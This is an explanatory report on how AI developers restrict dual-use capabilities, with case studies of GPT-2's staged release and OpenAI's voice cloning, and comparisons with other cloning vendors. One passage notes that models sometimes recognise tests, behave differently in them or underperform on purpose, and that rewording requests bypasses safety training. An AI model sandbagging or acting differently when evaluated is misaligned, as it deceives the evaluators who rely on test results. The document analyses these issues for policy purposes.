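# How AI developers hold back capabilities that might be misused, and what this means for regulation

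## Why developers hold capabilities back and how they do it

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes build a model with an ability that is both useful and dangerous, then decide not to give it to everyone. A model is a trained program, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that produces text, computer code, images or speech on request. A capability is anything the model can do, whether or not its developer intended it, such as translating a contract, imitating a voice or finding a flaw in software. Misuse is deliberate harmful use by a person, not harm caused by a model's own unwanted behavior. Many capabilities are dual-use, meaning they can protect or harm. For example, a model that can find flaws in a bank's software could help the bank's engineers fix them or help a thief exploit them.

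Holding capabilities back is a fairly new practice in AI. Researchers traditionally published their methods and code, often with the trained model, so that other scientists could check and extend the work. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral dissertation based on 42 interviews, traces how some of them began to depart from that custom. In 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 became the first prominent language model to be released in stages. OpenAI then gave researchers and outside programmers access to its successor, GPT-3, through a platform that the company controlled. Developers still use both arrangements because they have to choose who gets a capability before they know how much harm will follow.

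### What a developer does not know

A company whose new model finds software flaws may not know what the model can do, for instance whether it can break into a well-defended system or only pass exercises. The company also does not know who would use the model for harm, or how much a release would add to the tools criminals already have.

The last of these quantities is usually called marginal risk. It is the harm a release adds beyond what would happen anyway with tools already available. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built a framework for assessing marginal risk and surveyed seven kinds of misuse, from scams to biological weapons. They found that for most of these, past studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. Uplift is a narrower measure of how much better people perform a harmful task with a model than with other available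 tools. A novice who completes a dangerous laboratory procedure with a model's help, but fails with a search engine, has received uplift. Marginal risk also depends on how many such novices exist, whether they would have found another model, and how well society can defend itself.

Both measures need a baseline, and the result depends on which one is used. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, compares a model's help with biological weapons to that of the tools available in 2021. A developer could instead compare each new model with whatever is on the market that month. This looks more realistic, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that small increases compound. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by a tenth over the one before, each increase looks modest, but the total risk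 ends up about 2.6 times as high.

Testing before release only partly shows what a model can do. A developer can set the model exercises or hire a red team, people who attack the model as an adversary would. A successful exercise or attack is much more informative than a failed one, for reasons that Bengio and colleagues collect. Many benchmarks do not measure the skill they claim to measure. Models increasingly recognize some tasks as tests and behave differently in them, and in experiments some have performed below their real ability. Simple rewording, such as putting a harmful request in the past tense, has bypassed safety training. A red team that finds nothing may just have lacked time or access. Even the company that built a model can remain unsure of its abilities. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in an unreleased model, Astra. The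 company needed more than three weeks of further evaluation before it concluded, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that the model had reached that level.

Tests reveal almost nothing about who would misuse a model, because examining a program can't show what its future users intend. Newer methods help only slightly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which the developer takes conversations from earlier models, with identifying details removed, has the new model write the next reply, and counts the bad replies. This gives the developer a forecast that it can later check against real use. But the conversations come from people who used the old model, so they leave out anyone who comes to the new one because it can break into computers. *Beyond Release* (2025) stresses that convenience matters too, because a simple interface lets malicious people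 with few computer skills use a model, even when its underlying capability has not changed.

The best evidence about misuse comes from real-world use. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) compares this to medical devices, where an American incident database exposed race-based failures and health officials then rewrote their guidelines for trials. A developer that wants this evidence without the full danger has to give only some people access.

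### The options between full release and none

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access to an AI system: fully closed, staged, hosted, programmatic, downloadable and fully open. Most of the differences between them concern access to the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. A model is called open-weight if anyone can download its weights. Developers also restrict things that Solaiman's scale does not separate, such as a single function or a body of training data.

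| Option | What the developer does | Can it take the capability back? |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker versions first | Releases a less able model, watches what happens, then releases stronger ones | It can cancel the later steps, but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded |
| Hosted access without the weights | Runs the model on computers it controls and answers requests over the internet | Yes, for future use; users keep the answers they already have |
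| Vetted access | Checks who users are and what they want the capability for | Yes, account by account |
| Blocking one function | Trains the model to refuse certain requests, or filters requests and answers | On a hosted model it can tighten the block at any time; with open weights, users can strip the block out |
| Removing training data | Leaves dangerous material out, so that the model never learns it | There is little to take back, though people with the weights may train the missing knowledge in |
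| Internal use only | Lets employees use the model and gives outsiders nothing | Yes, unless someone steals the weights |

Releasing a model's weights is the one choice that a developer cannot reverse. Sites that host the files can delete their copies, which stops casual users, but anyone who saved the files keeps them. The developer cannot see what these people do with the files or be sure that they will install a corrected version. Kapoor and colleagues note that the developer of a closed model can, in theory, reduce or block access when misuse appears. Most restrictions are easy to lift later, but a developer that removed data from training has to train the model further to restore the capability.

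Bengio and colleagues report that removing training data can resist later attempts to retrain a model for harm ten times as well as defenses added after training, though the model may also lose some useful knowledge. Refusals and filters are cheaper and easier to adjust, but attackers still often get past them. Developers therefore combine methods. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, pairs a blocked function with vetted access by automatically filtering requests about chemical and biological weapons but exempting trusted users from the filters.

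Limiting a model to internal use mostly prevents misuse by outsiders, but it doesn't remove the risk of theft or of harm from what the model does by itself during development. OpenAI wrote in its August 2026 statement *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities. The company had paused one kind of training for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring.

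### Safety policies and capability thresholds

Many large developers have published safety policies that set out in advance when they will use such measures. These policies link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, and a capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds for hacking. A model is "High" if, for example, it automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations, and the company must then have strong safeguards in place before release. A model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, and the safeguards must then be in place during development too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company calls a voluntary framework, also matches thresholds to safeguards. These policies change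 often. OpenAI was rewriting its own in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The policies mainly cover whether a model may be released and with what safeguards. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) object in *The Oracle's Gambit* that this ignores the timing of a release, which is often what a developer has to decide.

### A worked example

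Suppose a capability would give its users 10 units of benefit a month but has a 5% chance of enabling misuse that does 1,000 units of harm. The developer could spend three months building safeguards that remove 90% of that harm.

Releasing now carries an expected loss of 5% of 1,000, which is 50. Waiting costs three months of benefits, which is 30, plus the harm that gets past the safeguards, 5% of 100, which is 5. The total is 35, so the developer should wait. In general, waiting is better when

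*chance of misuse × cost of misuse × share of harm removed > monthly benefit × months of delay.*

With these figures, the two sides are equal when the chance of misuse is 30 ÷ 900, or about 3.3%. A developer should therefore wait if it estimates the chance at 5% and release if it estimates 2.5%, but none of the tests described above could distinguish between those two estimates.

The other inputs are guesses as well, and changing any of them can flip the answer:

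| Change to the example | Expected loss, release now | Expected loss, wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 35 | Wait |
| Chance of misuse is 2% | 20 | 32 | Release |
| Misuse costs 10,000 | 500 | 80 | Wait |
| Safeguards remove only half the harm | 50 | 55 | Release |
| Safeguards take six months | 50 | 65 | Release |
| Developer can withdraw the model after a fifth of the harm | 10 | 31 | Release |

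In the row on withdrawal, the harm from a mistaken release falls from 1,000 to 200 because a developer can take a hosted model offline after criminals begin to abuse it but before they have done their worst. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* uses this reasoning to rate most misuse of hosted models as relatively low-stakes, because small-scale misuse will probably happen and be noticed before large-scale misuse happens. This is plausible for fraud or routine hacking, but much less reassuring where the first serious misuse could be the catastrophe, as with a biological weapon.

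Developers cannot withdraw a model once they have released its weights, and safeguards that users can remove may prevent very little of the harm. Waiting can still be worthwhile because of what the developer learns. Suppose three months of restricted use would settle for certain whether the misuse would happen, and the developer would then permanently withhold a dangerous model. Its expected loss from waiting would be 30 units plus 5% of the benefits given up in the bad case. That is less than the expected loss of 50 from immediate release as long as those benefits total less than 400 units, or forty months' worth. Real trials are never this conclusive, but the example shows that information is more valuable before a decision that cannot be undone.

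The reasoning so far does not account for other developers. If a rival is about to release the same capability, the harm and the benefit may both occur whatever this developer does.

### The case against delay

The 10 units a month stand for people who would have used the capability, some of them for protection. A hospital's technicians, for example, could have found the flaw in their own systems first. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, argues more broadly that holding a model back widens the gap between what insiders and the public can do, because the developer's employees keep using it. Meanwhile, outside researchers and defenders go without the model. Society learns late what the technology can do, and may then face one large jump instead of several small steps that would have been easier to absorb. The essay focuses on loss of control and concentrated power,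 but it also addresses misuse. For misuse, it considers delay good in the near term, unclear in its effects over one to five years, and likely but not conclusively bad after that. It tentatively recommends delaying public release only when the developer also slows development and internal use. This recommendation is based on judgment, and the essay does not measure the benefits lost.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models part of this argument mathematically. A state agency or a rich criminal group can steal a model, buy access through a middleman, or switch to a foreign substitute. Small defenders often can't do any of these, so a restriction may delay them for longer than the attackers it targets. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find an adequate substitute, and defenders take about 1.43 years. After one year of restriction,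 about 61% of those attackers would have an equivalent, compared with 50% of defenders. An open release would therefore have closed a larger gap for the defenders than for the attackers.

This argument for release is weaker than it first appears, and Commey says it does not settle the matter. Unskilled, opportunistic attackers have almost no way to get a substitute, so an open release gives them nearly the whole capability, and there may be many of them. The acquisition times are also assumptions. Each of the four release policies in the model comes out best under some set of numbers, and how often each does so depends strongly on the range of numbers Commey allows.

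Developers can delay attackers without delaying defenders by giving the model to selected defenders first. Landolt and colleagues modeled this for software security. An attacker has to find a flaw, write an exploit and use it. A defender has to find the same flaw, write a repair, test it, ship it and then wait for people to install it. The attacker's process is still shorter if both sides receive the model on the same day, and neither side gains if nobody receives it. In their analysis, a period of defender-only access does better than either option across the range of capability estimates they tried. Those estimates came from a panel of language models, not from observed attacks, so the result supports the reasoning for early access more than any particular number of weeks.

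The head start is also easy to lose. Defenders must deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If the window lasts three months, a typical defender needs three months on average, and attackers acquire substitutes at Commey's baseline rate, the defender has only about a 57% chance of finishing in time. Everyone outside the chosen group has no access in the meantime, which is why *Beware delaying public deployment* counts limited access as missing most of the benefits of a public release.

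These objections are probably stronger for some capabilities than for others. According to the same essay, attackers likely have a bigger advantage over defenders in biology than in hacking, but a model can refuse dangerous biological requests without depriving defenders of much. In hacking, a defender may need an answer to exactly the same request an attacker would send.

### Why a developer might hold back anyway

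So far the example has counted everyone's gains and losses, but Commey represents a private developer as weighing its profit against only the share of the harm that falls on it. If the developer in the example earns the full 10 units a month, it gives up 30 units by waiting and spares the world an expected 45 units of harm. Waiting is therefore worthwhile for the developer only if it would bear at least two-thirds of that harm, and usually it would bear far less. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a market failure, because much of the damage falls on third parties, it is often hard to trace, and the law on who must pay for it remains unclear.

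Several motives could explain why developers hold capabilities back. The people in charge may want to prevent harm. They may fear liability, especially where the law is uncertain, or damage to the company's reputation if its product is used in a crime. Visible restraint may also win influence with lawmakers, either by persuading them that companies can govern themselves or by encouraging rules that burden competitors more. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell can also advertise how powerful it is. Finally, very large models take a lot of computing power to run, so a developer may have to ration access because it lacks the chips to serve everybody.

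An outsider can seldom tell these reasons apart. Each can lead to the same act and the same press release, and a company may have several at once, as when its safety staff and sales staff favor the same delay for different reasons. The facts that would distinguish them, including full test results, spare computing capacity, legal advice and sales forecasts, are mostly private. Under OpenAI's framework, for instance, an internal safety group makes recommendations that the company's leadership can approve or reject, overseen by a board committee. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

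How a company restricts access, and when it stops, can suggest whether it is short of chips or worried about misuse. A company short of chips would likely limit heavy users, whoever they are, and loosen those limits once it has more capacity. A company worried about misuse would likely restrict access based on who customers are and what they want to do, even if they make few requests, until it has better safeguards. If the new chips and safeguards arrive in the same month, the timing doesn't show which reason applied.

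## GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory that had begun as a non-profit, announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, and declined in the same post to release the full model. The company had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages. When a user typed in a few lines, the model continued them. Given an invented opening about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it made up a biologist named Jorge Pérez from the University of La Paz and described how he found their valley.

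According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, could stay coherent for a page or more. About half its attempts were reasonable on subjects common online, such as Brexit. It did worse on technical subjects, and it sometimes repeated itself, changed topic abruptly or described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. With extra training on Amazon reviews, it could write new ones for a given star rating and product category.

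OpenAI named four possible misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, faked or abusive social media posts produced in bulk, and automated spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). It had not measured how much GPT-2 would add to any of them. The worry came largely from employees trying the model. A senior employee whom Shevlane calls Cameron remembered colleagues asking whether "deep fakes for text" were a danger, and some urging the company not to release the model before the November 2018 US midterms.

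OpenAI withheld the weights of the larger models, the training data and the training code. It released a much smaller model, code for generating text with it, and a technical paper. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work. Cameron told Shevlane that the decision was partly symbolic. Staff expected later models to be more dangerous and wanted researchers to get used to withholding work before it mattered. They had also seen Google describe similar work in January and wanted to speak first.

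### Four releases in nine months

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It introduced the plan to release larger and larger versions of GPT-2, and the name "staged release", in an update in May.

| Date in 2019 | Model released | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four models, part of the training data, a simple detector |
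| August 20 | 774 million | A first report on the release and a template contract for sharing models |
| November 5 | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

OpenAI's early posts gave slightly lower counts for the three smaller models (117, 345 and 762 million).

During the delay, the company shared the larger models with four outside research groups, two of which studied misuse directly. MIT Technology Review credited the four groups with quantifying threats that had been speculative.

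Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, working with Cornell University, tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. In their first experiments, a person picked out the better samples. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of readers in one group judged the model's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. The second experiment used no human selection. Each model generated 300 stories from the first sentence of an article about a seized North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray advertisements. For each model, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined ten-point scale, the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, although the full model's best stories did somewhat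 better.

OpenAI took that small gap as a reason to release the full model. This marginal-risk argument used as its baseline a model that OpenAI itself had released eleven weeks earlier. Measured against the May release, the gap was more than four times as large. The experiment also used only one news story, and readers who find an article credible do not necessarily change their opinions because of it.

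The other group, at the Middlebury Institute's center on terrorism and extremism, further trained copies of GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, jihadist and anarchist. The researchers had each copy complete the phrase "The greatest danger facing the world today is" and generated about 50 long passages per copy. They analyzed keywords and topics and found that the passages mostly matched the intended ideology, though one from the far-right copy attacked Christianity for several lines before returning to attacks on Islam. So a group with some programming skill could have automated its propaganda. The study did not test whether anyone would have read that propaganda or joined the group because of it.

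### Detectors

If software could reliably recognize GPT-2's writing, websites could remove it and the model would be less dangerous. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) described several detectors. On unrestricted output, a simple detector based on word frequencies was right 88% of the time for the smallest model but only 74% for the largest. Another language model, trained for the task, reached about 95% on the largest model's output in a test with equal numbers of human and machine texts. It needed roughly 70 words to pass 90%, and many social media posts are shorter than that. In the Middlebury group's small test, a detector from another laboratory was much less accurate after GPT-2 had been retrained on new material.

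A detector that is right 95% of the time is not accurate enough to screen online posts for synthetic text. Suppose 1% of a million posts are synthetic and the detector is equally accurate on synthetic and genuine posts. It will catch 9,500 of the 10,000 synthetic posts but also flag 49,500 genuine ones, so about five in six flagged posts will be genuine. OpenAI thought a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. At 99.9%, about one in eleven flagged posts would be genuine. The company concluded that websites would also have to consider signals such as how fast an account posts and which accounts share an internet address. It published its detector even though it knew this would help some people evade it.

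### Looking for misuse

OpenAI also watched forums where people had previously organized disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, which it attributed to press coverage and which had declined by mid-May. Those involved mostly showed little technical understanding. By November, OpenAI had seen discussion of spam and phishing but no code or actual cases, and it announced that it had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far." This, along with beneficial uses such as tools that complete a programmer's code, gave the company confidence to release the full model.

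That finding is fair evidence that few amateurs who ask each other for help on public forums were managing to misuse the model, since they would probably have been noticed. It is almost no evidence about government agencies or professional criminal groups, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged. They knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2, and wrote that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to countering the most skilled groups. Some misuse may also have gone unnoticed because fake text is designed to pass as genuine.

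Learning about a large model from smaller ones also depends on misuse growing gradually with ability. If a spammer has no use for a generator until it is reliable enough to run unattended, the weaker versions will look harmless even if the full model is not. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as outputs became more reliable. Until November, hardly anyone outside the company had the full model, so withholding it may partly explain the absence of misuse.

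### Copies by outsiders

OpenAI could delay GPT-2 only as long as everyone else who could build it also waited. The methods were public, the training text came from the open web, and Shevlane estimates the computing cost at roughly $25,000 to $50,000. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model.

The first near-equivalent to GPT-2 came in late May from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Their model, Grover, specialized in fake news, and readers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. The team withheld the largest version from the public but published the training code. They also sent the model to researchers who asked by email, vetting them largely by searching the web for their names.

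In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless somebody changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it, using free computing from Google that he valued at around $43,000. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, called him and explained how propagandists might use such a model, but Leahy was only partly persuaded. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, then conceded that releasing this model would do little harm, but argued that researchers who ask for time to check whether a system is dangerous should get it, because one day a system really will be. Leahy agreed at once and kept his model private. It turned out to be much weaker than the original.

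On August 22, two days after OpenAI's third release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2. It performed slightly worse than OpenAI's largest model and better than its second largest. They had originally wanted to study GPT-2 itself but had not received access. Google again supplied the computing power. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google's motive was commercial, since its chips were then the easiest to train such models on and published projects advertised them. In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a model slightly larger than GPT-2 and easier to steer toward a chosen style or subject.

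Other organizations did wait. Hugging Face, a start-up committed to open software, said it would not release a bigger model before OpenAI did. AI21 Labs followed the same schedule, though it said it thought the fake-news risk was exaggerated. Nvidia published code for training an 8.3-billion-parameter model but not the model itself. Shevlane attributes some of this restraint to company hierarchies. A firm has lawyers and press officers who worry about bad headlines, and it can review its researchers' papers, whereas a university has much less power to stop a student from publishing.

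Shevlane calls the result a partial success that kept a comparable model from malicious users for about four to seven months. That seems fair, but the result also shows that one company's restraint gives weak protection when many others can do the same work. If five groups each have an independent 80% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is about 33%. Withholding also prompted some of the copying. Leahy found the project more exciting because the model was off limits, and the Grover team built its own model after finding OpenAI's terms of access too narrow for its research. Cameron acknowledged that the spread of similar models contributed to the decision to release in November.

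### The objections

Many researchers thought the announcement was a publicity stunt. OpenAI had briefed journalists before other scientists, at a time when it was moving away from non-profit status and raising money. Specialists saw GPT-2 as a modest advance using familiar methods, so calling it dangerous sounded to them like claiming a breakthrough. OpenAI's staff told Shevlane that they had wanted to reach people outside the field because AI researchers could not solve the problem of misuse alone. This explains why they spoke to the press, but not why they did so before briefing other scientists.

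A more practical complaint was that secrecy hurt the people best placed to build defenses. Rowan Zellers, who led the Grover project, thought that not releasing the model was the biggest danger, because researchers who could not study it would have no defense when someone hostile built a better model. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), posted the day after the announcement, argued for release because that side had received little thoughtful attention, though its author did not claim to know the right answer. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* supported OpenAI's decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that researchers have to consider how people will misuse what they release.

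OpenAI replied that open models help attackers as well as defenders, that detectors are fallible, and that each extra partner adds to the risk of a leak or theft. It also thought disinformation specialists knew more than AI researchers about how propagandists would behave. Zellers was right that access produced useful work, since Grover proved good at detecting text it had generated. But a detector protects people only if websites install it and attackers fail to get around it. Four partnerships were also very few for a question this broad, and some researchers who were left out went on to build copies of GPT-2.

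OpenAI published its reasoning and evidence, invited comment and consulted other laboratories, but nobody outside the company could overrule its decision. It also chose its own partners, and its template contract required them to submit any paper to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher and allowed OpenAI to block it on safety grounds. Two years later, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford researchers, proposed that a neutral "staged release board" or federal auditors decide who gets early access. Researchers auditing a model would then have less reason to fear losing access to it over an unflattering finding.

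### Norms without rules

OpenAI hoped the case would lead AI researchers to agree on when to withhold their work. It said biotechnology and computer security had long debated the same question. In March 2019 it held a dinner with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include the large technology companies. The guests discussed whether laboratories should check papers for malicious uses before publishing, but did not agree. In their final report, Solaiman and colleagues asked for better methods of weighing risks against benefits, a system that would let researchers use several models after passing one check, and more communication between laboratories. OpenAI had been largely unable to find out how much progress other groups had made in copying GPT-2.

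OpenAI also asked governments to monitor the spread and social effects of AI more systematically and to measure how fast AI capabilities were improving. It suggested that politicians consider penalties for misuse. Clark testified to Congress in June and presented staged release as a prototype for responsible norms. None of this led to a binding rule on releasing models.

After GPT-2, the Partnership on AI drew up questions for researchers to ask themselves before publishing. This self-review was voluntary and easy to satisfy. Salesforce worked through the questions before it released CTRL, but the Partnership's staff made no recommendation for or against release, and Salesforce kept its answers confidential.

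### How the decision looks now

Far stronger text models are in general use today, and OpenAI now thinks it was too cautious with GPT-2, given what the model could do. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* attributes this to an old belief that very powerful AI would arrive in one sudden jump, so the only way to prepare was to treat weak systems as dangerous. The company now prefers "iterative deployment", releasing each system and learning from how people use it. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. He thinks the GPT-2 release foreshadowed iterative deployment. From May 2019 onward, OpenAI did study each version before releasing the next, which supports his view, but its February announcement contained no such plan.

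The harms that OpenAI feared from GPT-2 did not materialize. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* suggests that this was partly because alternatives were already available, and contrasts the case with Anthropic's decision to restrict a model in 2026, which had better evidence behind it. Delaying GPT-2's release did not make the model safer. The weights that OpenAI published in November had no filter, and the license merely asked people to use them responsibly. OpenAI did gain some information, a detector and practice at a procedure, and the drawbacks were modest because smaller versions were available throughout. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, made a judgment in 2019 that still looks about right: staged release was not particularly useful for work so easy to copy, but might be useful as a precedent.

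It is harder to say whether OpenAI was wrong about machine-written disinformation in general. After two years of running GPT-3 and other models as a hosted service, OpenAI reported that misuse often differed from what it had feared most. In April 2025 it downgraded persuasion and deception in its safety policy and relied on its terms of service to address disinformation. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organization that fights manipulated media, told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Another safety researcher found the change reasonable, partly because a model's ability to manipulate people is hard to test before release.

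## Voice cloning in 2024

Voice-cloning software takes a recording of someone speaking and generates new speech in that person's voice. When OpenAI announced its own version, Voice Engine, in March 2024, scammers could already buy the same capability from other companies. With GPT-2, by contrast, outsiders had needed months to catch up.

According to OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), Voice Engine needed only a text to read and a single 15-second sample of the speaker. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that the model learned from recordings paired with transcripts which sounds a speaker would probably make for a given text. To produce speech, it started from random noise and refined it step by step until the result resembled how the person in the sample would say the words. It needed no extra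 training for each new speaker.

OpenAI had built Voice Engine in late 2022 and was already making money from it. The model had supplied ChatGPT's voices since September 2023. That November, the company began offering developers six preset voices, each based on a 15-second recording by a professional actor. OpenAI held back only the function that would let customers upload a recording of their choice. Holding it back cost OpenAI fairly little, because the company could keep selling synthetic speech.

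### The preview and its conditions

Late in 2023 OpenAI gave a small group of partners access to its voice-cloning function. HeyGen, a video company, used it to translate people's speech into other languages while keeping their own voices. Livox, which makes communication devices for people with disabilities, used it to give people who cannot speak a more natural voice. Doctors at Lifespan, an American health system, restored the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech to a brain tumor, using audio from a video the patient had recorded for a school project. A scammer could clone someone's voice from a short social media clip in the same way.

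Partners had to get the speaker's explicit and informed consent and tell listeners that the voice was synthetic. They could not impersonate anyone without consent or a legal right, or let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio so it could trace clips back to Voice Engine, and monitored how partners used the model. It thought any company that widely released such technology should also verify that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice, and keep a "no-go" list to block voices too similar to those of prominent people.

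OpenAI had apparently planned to go further. All Global News' *OpenAI Voice Cloning Tool* recounts that a draft announcement seen by TechCrunch set a release to about 100 trusted developers for March 7, 2024. On March 29, OpenAI announced a preview but no wide release, and said the risks were especially pressing in an election year.

OpenAI also called for banks to stop using voices to verify customers, governments to explore policies protecting people's voices, the public to learn what AI could fake, and developers to speed up work on tracing where audio and video come from. It had been demonstrating the technology to senior policymakers since the previous summer. The four measures would help against anyone's cloning software, so they probably mattered more than whether OpenAI sold its own.

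### What became of Voice Engine

OpenAI kept the restriction in its newer models. In June 2024 it announced that GPT-4o, which could process and produce speech directly, would speak only in preset voices. The Decoder reported in March 2025 that developers still could not clone a voice with OpenAI's latest speech models, and that GPT-4o appeared to have replaced Voice Engine.

OpenAI later offered the withheld function under the name Custom Voices. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access for companies that wanted a distinctive voice for their brand or customer service. Customers still had to be eligible and apply through OpenAI's sales staff, as they did in autumn 2026. OpenAI's developer guide requires two recordings of the same person, one of them a fixed sentence consenting to the cloning. The system rejects the recordings if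 the speakers don't match, and each organization can make at most 20 voices this way. Any developer who pays for OpenAI's models can create a voice from a written description, such as "a calm adult with a mid-range pitch", but the rules forbid asking for a named person's voice.

OpenAI took under two years to extend voice cloning from a few partners to vetted customers, and after two and a half years had not made it generally available. The consent check closely resembles the one OpenAI called for in 2024. Selling through account managers is consistent with concern about misuse, but it is also an ordinary way to sell an expensive product to large companies.

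### Microsoft and the companies that sold cloning

Microsoft was stricter with VALL-E 2, the second speech model in its VALL-E family. On two standard collections of recorded speech, the model's output scored better than the real recordings for accuracy, naturalness and similarity to the speaker. Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* calls it "purely a research project" and mentions no plans to put it in a product or widen access. The company warned that the model could be used to fool systems that identify people by voice or to impersonate a particular speaker. In their experiments, its researchers assumed that the speaker had agreed to have their voice cloned. If the model were used on other people, the company wanted a way to confirm their approval and a tool to detect synthetic speech.

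Meanwhile, anyone could buy voice cloning from companies such as ElevenLabs. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls in which a copy of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee on behalf of the non-profit Consumer Reports, Brookman (2025) attributes the calls to a political consultant and a magician who used ElevenLabs' software. Voice fraud was already happening in 2019, when the head of a British energy company reportedly wired $240,000 to Hungary after a call from what sounded like his boss.

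In March 2025 Consumer Reports published a test of six voice cloning products. It chose companies that offered free or low-cost cloning and had different safeguards against misuse. For each product, researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from publicly available audio. They checked whether the company confirmed the speaker's consent and what it required of new customers. The results below come from Brookman's account, with details of the two stronger checks taken from NBC Miami.

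| Product | Check on the speaker's consent | Account needs only a name or email | How well the check worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | User ticks a box or makes a similar declaration | No | Did not prevent cloning |
| Speechify | Same | Yes | Did not prevent cloning |
| PlayHT | Same | Yes | Did not prevent cloning |
| Lovo | Same | Yes | Did not prevent cloning |
| Resemble AI | User must record the voice live | No | Researchers beat it by playing a recording from a computer |
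| Descript | Speaker must record a consent statement | Yes | Somewhat effective |

Four of the six voice cloning products that Consumer Reports examined had no technical check on consent, and only one had a check that was hard to get around. *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concludes that the four failed to take basic steps. Consumer Reports also wanted companies to collect credit card details, watermark their audio, block the voices of public figures, and refuse phrases common in scams.

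The sample was small and deliberately varied, so the test can't show what share of the whole market lacked safeguards. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* adds that some of the information came from the companies themselves and that not all of them replied. ElevenLabs did reply and, according to Biometric Update, listed customer screening, a spoken test called voice CAPTCHA, and a block on cloning the voices of hundreds of public figures. That block might prevent another imitation of a president, but it doesn't protect a family from someone who clones their grandson's voice from TikTok. The test used an ordinary employee's voice, which is closer to the grandson's case.

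At least one of the six still had weak checks in 2026. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students prepared for submission to state and federal authorities, describes tests of Speechify's free and paid services. The site now displayed a script to read aloud, but it accepted recordings of other words, and users could skip the script by uploading a file. The testers cloned Biden's voice from a speech and used the clone to reproduce the New Hampshire message. They also generated a fake call from a terrified grandchild asking for $5,000 in bail. Speechify advertised a $19-a-month plan that included cloning. The complaint is an advocate's case against the company, but its claims about the product are specific enough for a regulator to check.

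### How much fraud involves a cloned voice

Nobody has a good count of fraud that uses cloned voices. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints from the public with a reported link to AI and losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion in losses reported that year. About 70% of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, which may involve chatbots, fake profiles or celebrity videos as well as voices. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Some business fraud also uses cloned voices, but the FBI does not separate it from fraud that uses AI-written emails.

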